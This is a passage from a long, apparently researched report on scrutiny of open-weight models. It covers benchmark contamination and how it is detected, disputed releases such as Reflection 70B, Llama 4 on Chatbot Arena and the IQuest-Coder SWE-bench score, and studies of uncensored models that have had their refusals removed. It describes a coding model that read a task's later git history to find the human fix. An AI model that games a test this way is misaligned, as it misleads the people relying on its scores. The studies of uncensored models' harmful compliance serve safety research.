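Homer led its base by 1.25 percentage points on the test questions. The unrounded figures are consistent with a total of 15,000 checks, which would mean Homer completed 187 more sequences than the base. That may be more than luck, but extra training on any similar mathematics can produce such a gap without leaked questions, because it makes mathematical text easier to predict. Homer also gained 0.80 points on the official training questions, which developers are free to use.

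Xu and colleagues deal with this problem by having another model reword the questions, then repeating the test. A model that has become better at mathematics should improve about equally on both versions, while one that has memorized the original questions should do better on the originals. fblgit posted no results for reworded questions. Xu and colleagues also warn that no single threshold works for every model, because size and training affect the scores.

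The base model had probably also seen many of the questions before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each question in a 500-question subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the questions word for word, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, completed 54.6%. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%. On a set of newer problems, none of the three completed any question word for word.

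The same paper tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two years of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. The model completed six problems from 2024 and none from 2025. If it had been equally likely to complete problems from either year, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Cybertron was also built on Qwen2.5, so it could have been contaminated even if fblgit was telling the truth about there being no contamination "from our side".

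*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the experiment and included a newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Both this model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered about 58 to 60% of the MATH subset correctly when the end of each question was missing, compared with 0 to 3% of the 2025 AIME. Part of that drop must come from difficulty, since AIME problems are much harder even with the whole question. Completing the missing text word for word is better evidence that a model was trained on the test, because the model doesn't have to solve anything.

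Homer's author had doubts about the five-word test but searched the training data anyway and found stronger evidence. OpenMathInstruct-2, a large public dataset from Nvidia, contained close matches for some of the hardest MATH test questions. One test question asks for k when −2x² + 4x + 5 is rewritten as a(x − h)² + k, and the dataset had the same question about 3x² + 4x + 5. Another asks for the smallest value of ab + ac + bc when a² + b² + c² equals 1, and the dataset had the same question with 9 instead of 1. The author thought there could be hundreds or thousands of such pairs.

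These near-copies have different answers from the test questions. In the first pair, k is 7 in the test question and 11/3 in the dataset's version, so a model that repeated the memorized answer would get the test question wrong, but it would have been trained on the exact method the question requires. Whether this is cheating or ordinary studying is debatable, and nobody measured how much it raised Homer's score. The author apologized and promised to clean the data. Staff added a flag with a link to the thread and said they had not yet found a detection method that was "systematically reliable".

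### When the accuser is a competitor

fblgit had something to gain from the accusation. Featherless' *Cybertron v4 UNA-MGS*, a hosting company's page about fblgit's model, presents Cybertron as a top model of its size "without contamination" as of 21 November 2024 and compares its contamination scores with Homer's. A flag on Homer would remove a rival from the default ranking. The near-copies were real all the same, and a competitor may be the only person willing to spend an evening running the test.

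An earlier accusation by the same user failed. In another thread titled *FLAG*, fblgit (2024) reported in June 2024 that a model called Luxia had 29% more contamination on GSM8K than its previous version. The figure of 0.29 came from an older detection program whose instructions, as Luxia's developers pointed out, treat a result above 0.85 as a sign that a model probably trained on the test. The developers also said that fblgit had compared the model with the wrong base, and they got 0.34 with the right one.

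The developers had an innocent explanation for Luxia's higher score, too. The board had been cutting off the earlier version's answers at the first colon, so they had retrained the model to use fewer colons. Staff had already agreed to flag Luxia because nobody had replied within a week, but they found the explanation convincing and removed the flag.

In a later case, fblgit did run the reworded questions. fblgit, in *[FLAG] contamination MATH bond005/meno-tiny-0.1*, claimed that a small fine-tune had been trained on OpenMathInstruct-2, which the model's author denied. On the original MATH questions, the five-word score rose from 27.1% for the base model to 35.2% for the fine-tune. It rose about as much on three reworded versions, by 8.1 to 8.5 points. By Xu and colleagues' reasoning, this suggests that the model had become better at predicting mathematics in general, but fblgit still called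 the contamination "a fact".

The GSM8K results were more suspicious because the model gained 3.0 points on the original questions but only 1.3 to 1.7 on the reworded ones. Training on GSM8K's official training questions, which have the same style, might also produce that gap.

### Paraphrases and soft contamination

Developers usually remove test questions from their data by searching for long runs of identical words. This method misses paraphrases and translations, as happened in July 2026 with Soofi S, a German and English model. Its developers had released one of their training datasets, and outsiders who read it found paraphrased questions in both languages from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

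*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains how the GPQA benchmark got into the model's training data. The developers had meant to paraphrase only the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but Hugging Face labels its single file "train" by default, so their software included it. During the last phase of training, the score on GPQA's Diamond subset rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. The developers were watching for sudden jumps, and the 11.1-point gain didn't stand out because scores on a programming test rose by 18.3 points over the same phase. Some of the GPQA gain may have been genuine. The developers withdrew the GPQA results and found that three other benchmarks had got into the data in the same way.

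In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem on a larger scale. They call a training example "soft" contamination if it means the same as a test question but shares little of its wording. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. They used a program to convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning, and then to find the training texts closest to each test question. They used another model to classify which of these were true duplicates, and checked 190 of its classifications by hand.

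Olmo's training data contained at least one duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems checked from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Many of these duplicates may not have been copied. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which thousands of programmers must have written independently. The data also contained exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported a score.

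To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 clean examples. They then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by rewritten questions from MuSR, a reasoning test with long stories such as murder mysteries. The rewritten questions covered only half of the test, so the other half showed whether the benefit spread:

| Model | Gain on the half used for training (points) | Gain on the other half (points) |
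|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The models improved on questions they had never seen in any form. Olmo's score on a different set of mysteries stayed about the same, which suggests that it had learned to answer MuSR questions more than to reason. The improvement on unseen questions weakens the case for private test questions as a defense, because practice on similar public questions can raise the score on hidden ones. In another experiment the gains were broader, and training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised Olmo's score on a separate programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%.

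### Detecting contamination from a model's confidence

The five-word test can miss paraphrases because it looks for exact wording. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CoDeC that can detect them. CoDeC measures how confidently the model predicts one item from a dataset, then places another item from that dataset before it and measures again. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra example usually raises its confidence, much as a sample question helps a student. If the model has memorized the dataset, the example adds nothing and may lower its confidence by disrupting its recall. The contamination score is the percentage of items on which confidence falls.

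The researchers tried CoDeC on 13 models whose training data they knew. When they compared a dataset that a model had trained on with one it hadn't, CoDeC gave the first a higher score 99.9% of the time. Three older methods did so 76 to 90% of the time. About 100 items are enough for a stable score, so a hobbyist could run the test on a small benchmark.

CoDeC would still not have settled most arguments on the leaderboard. Datasets a model hasn't seen usually score below 20%, but some reach 60%, and Zawalski and colleagues advise comparing several models on the same test. They treat a score above 80% as a warning sign, but training on closely related material can also produce such a score. When they trained a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high on other MMLU questions. The method therefore can't distinguish a developer who used a benchmark's official training questions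 from one who used the test itself. Of more than 40 recent models, most scored well below 80%.

### What required the weights

Advocates of open release might cite these cases as examples of outsiders checking models, but much of the work didn't depend on the weights:

| Case | Main evidence | Access it required |
|---|---|---|
| Garrulus and Turdus | The author's model card | None to the weights |
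| Merges of Garrulus and Turdus | Parents named on model cards | None to the weights |
| Homer | Near-copies in a public dataset | The training data |
| Soofi S | Paraphrased questions in a published dataset | The training data |
| Qwen2.5 and MATH | Word-for-word completion of questions | The model's output |
| CoDeC | Changes in the model's confidence | The probability of each token |

Weights were still useful. Hugging Face used them to run every model under the same conditions, and it excluded closed models partly because their developers can change them without warning. Testers can run the five-word test on a closed model, as Xu and colleagues point out, but many closed services don't supply the probabilities that CoDeC requires. Spiesberger and colleagues needed Olmo's training data to find the duplicates and its weights to measure the effect of contamination.

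Outsiders could point to the leaked questions when a model's author had disclosed its training data, but otherwise they had to rely on tests whose results often had an innocent explanation. Most downloads go to models whose training data isn't available. The flagging system also gave authors a reason not to name their datasets and parent models, since doing so made their models easier to flag. Spiesberger and colleagues worry about the same incentive, and ask readers not to assume that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose developers keep their data private.

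## Exposing releases that are not what they claim

Some releases advertise a score that nobody else can reproduce, or contain a different model from the one the developer described. These problems are more basic than contamination, which inflates a score that the model did achieve. Outsiders can check a release by rerunning the benchmarks, or by comparing its weights with those of known models to find out where it came from. If the developer also offers the model through an API, outsiders can send the same prompts to the API and to a downloaded copy and see whether the answers match.

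All three checks can mislead. A damaged file or a badly chosen prompt may cause a low score. Unrelated models can have weights that look alike. A developer can change the model behind an API at any time, so testers may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

### Reflection 70B

Matt Shumer, head of a small start-up called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on 5 September 2024 as "the world's top open-source model". He described it as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that found and fixed mistakes in its draft answers before replying. The announced scores included 99.2% on the arithmetic test GSM8K. According to Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, it became the top trending model on Hugging Face within a day. The hosting company Hyperbolic offered access to it, and OpenRouter soon did the same.

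The first failed replication came on 7 September, as VentureBeat (2024) reported. Artificial Analysis, an organization that evaluates models professionally, ran MMLU on the model. The model scored the same as Llama 3 70B, an older model, and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B. If the upload was what Shumer said it was, the extra training had made the model worse. Shumer replied the same day that the upload had gone wrong, that the files on Hugging Face mixed the weights of several models, and that the version on the company's own servers performed better.

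Meanwhile someone had compared the uploaded weights with Meta's and posted the result on the code-sharing site GitHub. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model differs less from the model it was made from than from any other. The upload looked like a variant of Llama 3, not of Llama 3.1. The comparison covered only the upload, so it couldn't show which model Shumer had tested before the launch.

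On the evening of 8 September, an X user called Shin Megami Boson accused Shumer of "fraud in the AI research community" and posted screenshots as evidence. About two hours later, Artificial Analysis reported on a private API that Shumer had let it use. The model behind the API performed impressively, though not as well as Shumer had claimed. Artificial Analysis added that it couldn't verify what it had tested, and asked why the developers had published a different version.

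Other users thought the API was serving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenRouter had been forwarding its customers' prompts there, and some of the replies looked like that model's. Testers also checked how the API split text into tokens, which differs between model families. They can do this by asking for a long word, limiting the reply to a few tokens and seeing where the word breaks off. In a Hugging Face thread opened by gileneo, one user listed the token evidence, the system message that testers had extracted, and signs that something was removing the word "Claude" from the replies. The user argued that an honest mix-up between two models would not have included a filter for that word. Air Street Press reports that the API then seemed to switch to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and finally a Llama model. OpenRouter withdrew access to the API.

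A second thread, also started by gileneo (2024), shows how easily people confused the download with the API. A user called nisten had run the model at home, could not reproduce any of the strange replies, and took this as evidence in Shumer's favor. Another user replied that it counted against him, because if the download didn't behave like the API, anyone who had benchmarked the API had not tested the download.

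The same thread includes results from someone called Kristoph, who used eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to test the version of Reflection that Hyperbolic was hosting. The model scored within one or two percent of Llama 3.1 70B in seven subjects and 3% higher in mathematics. Reflection may therefore have been a normal fine-tune with a small gain in one subject.

Shumer apologized on 10 September, saying he "got ahead of" himself. Sahil Chaudhary's company, Glaive AI, had supplied the training data, and Shumer was an investor in it. Chaudhary admitted that he could not reproduce the scores but denied running any other company's model. The developers also uploaded new weights, but The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that these did significantly worse than the private API.

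Chaudhary's post-mortem came out in early October, with weights, training data and code for anyone to check. It blamed a bug in the benchmarking code, which had mishandled responses from an outside API and inflated some results. A second report by VentureBeat (2024) gives the original and revised scores:

| Test | Announced in September (%) | Revised in October (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.04 |
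| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | 91 | 89.02 | −1.98 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.22 | −3.98 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 |

The bug might explain the two mathematics scores, which fell the most. It can't explain why Artificial Analysis got such a low MMLU score in September, because the revised MMLU score is higher than the one Shumer announced. Explaining that low score requires accepting the separate claim that the upload was faulty. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of Hyperbolic, also objected that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the scores when at least four had changed.

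Chaudhary said that some of the odd behavior was reproducible but that the API had neither used Claude nor filtered any words. A user on r/LocalLLaMA pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that sometimes called itself Claude. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the post-mortem is limited because weights published in October can't show what a server was running in September.

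Artificial Analysis showed that the upload scored far below the claims and that the private API scored better, though still below them. It did not identify the model behind the API. Ordinary users made the comparison with Llama 3 and gathered the evidence that the API relayed prompts to Claude. That evidence is strong, since a filter for a competitor's name is hard to explain innocently, but it consists of replies from a service that only Chaudhary's company could inspect. The fraud is still an allegation, and nobody has shown that Shumer knew of any such arrangement. Chaudhary says that Shumer had no access to the code or the servers.

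### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

During the Reflection affair, the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan warned that developers could easily manipulate the standard benchmarks, and he recommended private tests or the blind votes of Chatbot Arena instead. But votes only help someone choose a model if the voters saw the version that the developer released. Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, and the version of its Maverick model that Arena voters had liked turned out to be an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, which was different from the one people could download.

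In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were already judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores. At the end of the month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. The Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names without having to publish the results. The researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta just before Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

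A company that publishes only the best of many scores benefits from the winner's curse. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2. The gain in points depends on the standard deviation. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, which can't both be right if the spread of scores is the same.

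The researchers also ran a real test. Several of them worked at Cohere, which develops open-weight models, and they submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

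LMArena, the company behind the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It dismissed the simulation because the researchers had chosen the standard deviation arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism. It also said that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but it hardly answers the complaint. If noise alone can separate two identical models by four places, a company that is allowed to hide the lower score gains those places without improving its model.

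LMArena's best argument is that voting continues after release. By its own calculation, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points to the score, and this advantage fades as new votes come in. New votes should correct for luck, since a lucky score drifts back towards the model's real level. They would not have solved the problem with Llama 4, because more votes for the experimental version would only have given a more precise rating of a model that nobody could download.

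The two sides also argued over who received the Arena's data. Developers learn from the prompts and votes, and a company gets more of them when its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% of the data, while Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and said the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The 8.8% figure covers only 41 models with fully open licenses, and adding the 83 open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

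It is less clear how much the data helps. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much with human voters. The model probably would have gained something with them, because ArenaHard's questions came from the Arena.

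LMArena denied favoring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release, counting vision models. It promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena would also label the model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. The researchers had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time.

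### IQuest-Coder's programming score

The next case involved SWE-bench Verified, a test that a computer marks. In each task, the model tries to fix a real fault in a software project, using a copy of the project from before anyone fixed it. A folder called .git records every change to the project. If the people running the test copy that folder without deleting the later changes, it will contain the human programmer's solution.

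IQuestLab, the research arm of a Chinese hedge fund, released IQuest-Coder-V1 on 1 January 2026. It advertised a score of 81.4% for a model with 40 billion weights, above the 77.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading closed model at the time. Users on X, r/LocalLLaMA and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were suspicious, and one guessed that the model had trained on the test questions. But IQuestLab had published its trajectories, the step-by-step records of what the model did on each task, and people who read them saw the model looking up the later changes.

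The benchmark's maintainers already knew about the flaw. In another Hacker News discussion, one of them called it "a classic bug" in code that should have hidden the later history, and said the team had patched it. IQuestLab had used an outdated copy of the test. It reran the evaluation with the current version and got 76.2%, as AICYBR's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026) reported on 4 January. The correction removed 26 successes on the 500-task test.

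This looks more like carelessness than fraud, since a company trying to cheat would be unlikely to publish the proof. A Hacker News commenter still thought it reflected badly on the researchers, because looking at a few outputs would have revealed the problem. Professional evaluators take precautions against it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its staff delete all history after the date of the original fault report and block internet access. The project page for IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026) now gives the lower score and still offers the trajectories for download.

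### When similar weights mislead

On the day IQuest-Coder came out, the South Korean company Upstage faced a more serious accusation. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rather than building it from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage was taking part in a government program to develop Korean AI models, with an evaluation due in mid-January. Using a foreign model's weights could have been very damaging.

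Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between parts of the two models called LayerNorm weights. These are lists of numbers, 4,096 per list in both models, that control how strongly each signal passes through a layer. Cosine similarity treats two lists a and b as arrows and measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. But LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, so the lists from almost any two models point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one is high exactly where the other is low. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, and for these lists it is −1, the lowest possible value.

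Sionic AI later redid the comparison this way and published the results, which undermined its own accusation. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* includes two useful controls. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is a model that Microsoft developed independently. For each pair, these are the figures from the layer where the two models had the highest cosine similarity:

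| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT | Parent and fine-tune | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar's cosine similarity to Microsoft's model was as high as its similarity to GLM, the model Upstage had supposedly copied. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. In a copied model, each layer should resemble its counterpart much more than it resembles the other layers, but the average similarity was nearly the same for matching layers (0.950) as for the rest (0.940). The original analysis went wrong because nobody had checked how similar two unrelated models would look.

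Upstage's defense also had a weak point. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, correctly called the similarity a statistical illusion. But according to Digital Today, Kim also said that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model and that this showed the other 99.9996% to be completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko's test had not examined the rest. Sionic AI was more careful and concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle whether one model comes from another. A low correlation doesn't prove independence either, since a copier could rearrange a model's internal numbers without changing what the model does.

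The dispute ended within days, after Upstage held a public verification meeting in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the science minister thanked both chief executives and that a presidential adviser praised the debate as a sign of a healthy industry.

An earlier accusation against Huawei has not been resolved in the same way. The company released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper about it on GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had made Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which means expanding a smaller model into a larger one and training it further. The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, the weights that determine how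 a model relates each token to the others.

Pangu and Qwen have different sizes, so the researchers could not subtract one set of weights from the other. Instead, they measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer and compared the pattern across layers. This reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per model, and two unrelated models may produce similar patterns if training tends to shape early and late layers in the same way. Sionic AI found something similar with LayerNorm weights, whose overall size grows with depth in both Solar and GLM even though the individual weights don't match. A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate, but it means little without a measure of how often independent models score as high.

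Huawei's research lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the usual rules. Sharing code wouldn't explain similar weights, but it is compatible with training from scratch. The accusers are hard to assess. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, while the paper lists six names. The Decoder noted that someone then deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. Neither the deletion nor Huawei's denial proves the analysis wrong.

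### Speed and penalties

Outsiders worked fastest when the evidence was already public. They took two days to find that Reflection's upload fell short, and about three to get IQuest-Coder's score corrected. In 2024, according to Air Street Press, a group of Stanford students released a model called Llama 3-V, and others showed within a week that the students had plagiarized a model from Tsinghua University.

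The Arena's private testing took much longer to expose. Cohere's researchers first questioned the organizers in November 2024 and published their findings five months later. They had no weights to examine because the companies were testing unreleased models under false names. Instead, they had to collect battles one at a time and infer who owned each model. The model behind Reflection's API was even harder to identify, because outsiders could no longer test it once the service changed.

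Publicity also helped, because Reflection's and IQuest-Coder's developers claimed their models beat much better-known ones, which gave many people a reason to look closely. Most uploads to Hugging Face have fewer than a hundred downloads, so a false claim about one of them might go untested. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common such claims are.

The penalties were mild. Shumer lost credibility and the model lost its place on OpenRouter, but the reports mention no formal sanction. IQuestLab corrected a number and kept a competitive score. In its reply, LMArena announced new labels and clearer rules but no punishment for Meta. The flags on Hugging Face's old leaderboard were harsher in one respect, because they hid a model from the default ranking.

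False accusations had few consequences for the accusers. Ko received the minister's thanks, and the Pangu paper gave no author identity that anyone could easily check. But Upstage had to defend itself in public two weeks before a government evaluation, over a similarity that a comparison with one unrelated model would have explained.

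## What uncensored models do when researchers test them

When an uploader calls a model uncensored, hobbyists can test the claim with willingness scores, which rise as the model refuses and lectures less. Safety researchers have measured much the same behavior in models of this kind, but they count an answer to a dangerous request as a failure.

The researchers' tests show how reliably uncensored models comply and whether removing refusals changes anything else about them.

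### How often they comply

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) was the first large survey of these models. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe", "freed" and "roleplay". Filtering out image models and other unrelated types left 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. These repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

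A keyword search misses any uncensored model whose uploader used different words. It also picks up models that may not be uncensored, such as ordinary role-play models. FreedomIntelligence, one of the accounts with the most models in the survey, may be there only because its name contains "freed".

Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five ordinary releases, favoring large, recent models that would run on high-end home hardware. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them into a set of 49. Twelve were general, including requests for drug-making instructions, a phishing script and an argument denying the Holocaust. Another 14 involved practices that European Union law restricts, and 23 involved content that Chinese rules restrict.

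An LLM judge sorted each answer into one of seven classes, from gibberish to full compliance. Partial and full compliance counted as complying, while refusals, errors and safer alternatives did not. The ordinary models complied with 18.8% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 74.1%. If only full compliance counts, the averages are about 16% and 64%. The journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), published a month later, gives 19.2% and 80.0%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large in both versions.

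The two averages describe different sets of models. For three models, the preprint's results allow a direct comparison between the original and an uncensored version:

| Model | Original complied (%) | Uncensored version complied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41 | 59 |

The label "uncensored" doesn't reliably indicate how often a model will comply. Compliance among the modified models ranged from 35% to 96%, and the lowest complied less often than the unmodified DeepSeek model in the table. Hobbyists therefore have a practical reason to measure compliance rather than rely on a model's name.

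Sokhansanj also concluded that size made no real difference, since a modified model with 14 billion parameters complied with 88% of the requests and one with 70 billion complied with 57%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the three least compliant modified models, which include the two largest, all descend from Llama, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of family. The test also included no models smaller than 14 billion parameters, although the most common size in the survey was about 8 billion.

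Small differences between models' scores mean little here, as on the hobbyists' own leaderboards. The test has 49 requests, so a score of 78% has a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 87%. Half of the modified models scored within that range.

The choice of requests matters more. The requests based on Chinese rules include a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, and advice on organizing an unsanctioned strike. Many people would welcome a model that helps with these. In all six model families that Sokhansanj compared, the modified versions complied more often with the Chinese set (56 to 94%) than with the general set (35 to 77%), so the milder requests raised the overall average. But compliance also rose from almost zero to over 75% on the requests that Sokhansanj classed as harmful instructions,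 which include the drug and phishing requests.

These results don't measure harm, because the judge recorded only whether a model did what the user asked. It didn't check whether the model's instructions would work or whether a search engine would have supplied the same information. A small model can comply with a dangerous request but give wrong instructions. The UGI Leaderboard at least scores knowledge separately from willingness.

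### Counting copies and applications

A year later, the security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, studied what happens to uncensored models after their makers publish them. It searched for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using more keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as false matches. Sokhansanj's survey used fixed filtering rules and had no such step, so its total may include many false matches too, and nobody has a precise count. On the other hand, 10a Labs cites *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a cybercrime study that identified about 11,000 uncensored models from the relationships between them.

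10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. The copies stay available if Hugging Face removes the original. The originals and the copies mostly come from different people. About 89 new originals appeared each month until a tool automated the uncensoring in late 2025. After that, about 338 appeared each month.

Three accounts published 52% of the copies, but 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination between makers and copiers. Some of the concentration probably reflects how few people convert models in bulk. One of the three accounts, RichardErkhov, converts models of every kind, and its 364 uncensored copies are a tiny part of its collection of more than 26,000.

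The company also searched GitHub for software that uses, recommends or defaults to an uncensored model, and found 1,643 applications. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless software, even though 16% of the applications were for processing documents.

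The 25% figure comes from a single pass by a language model. No human checked a sample of the results, and 10a Labs did not measure the error rate. If the classifier caught every malicious application but also mislabelled one in ten of the rest, the true number would be about 274, or 17%. If it missed some malicious applications, the true number could be higher than 411.

A classification of software also can't show what anyone did with it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, or about seven each. Stars work like bookmarks, so most of these projects have probably attracted little attention. Of these, 257 were cybersecurity tools, which people can use to attack a network or test their own. Only nine were dedicated malware generators.

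Neither survey shows that willingness rankings cause downloads, because neither compared models' downloads with their leaderboard positions. 10a Labs's findings suggest that convenience matters a good deal. The number of new applications began rising in mid-2025, before the surge in new uncensored models, and 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their documentation. One model family accounts for 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to that family's presence in Ollama's library. A high ranking might still lead someone to add a model to such a library, but nobody has tested this.

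### What else changes in the model

Sokhansanj called the removal of refusals "surgical" because modified models produced only slightly more errors. But the test used only unsafe requests, so it could not show how the models handled other requests. Two papers from 2026 looked at other behavior. Their titles refer to uncensored models or to "abliteration", a common way of making them.

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave models a task they had no reason to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of reports about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote a sentence criticizing its own decision. The experiment covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, and each model answered five times for each company every week. Fafuła tested Gemma 4 26B,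 Qwen3 30B and an uncensored version of each, producing 21,600 decisions in total.

The original models never refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect:

| Change in the uncensored version | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
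| Concessions, such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |

Both uncensored models were more optimistic than their original versions. A rising market can't explain the gap, because both versions of each model read the same reports, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. None of the models could predict prices, before or after uncensoring. Confidence rose in one model family and fell in the other, although the change in Gemma was tiny.

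Of these results, only the increase in optimism confirmed a prediction that Fafuła had preregistered. The same uploader made both uncensored models, so the effects might come from that uploader's procedure and not from removing refusals in general. The experiment also used only one task, in Polish. Still, it is good evidence that these two models changed in ways that no refusal test would detect.

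Fafuła also compared the files of each pair of models and checked their templates, which arrange a prompt before the model reads it. The uncensored Gemma's template was outdated and garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the results and repeated the run with the correct one. A home user who downloaded the same model could have had the same problem without knowing why.

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tests whether a model that stops refusing political questions also stops repeating a government's position. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in the subject, but the design is careful. Ko compared two models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with their uncensored versions, all compressed to about 2 bits. Each model judged 22 pairs of opposing statements, most of them about Taiwan, and answered 27 open questions. Ko asked everything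 in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified ones used in mainland China.

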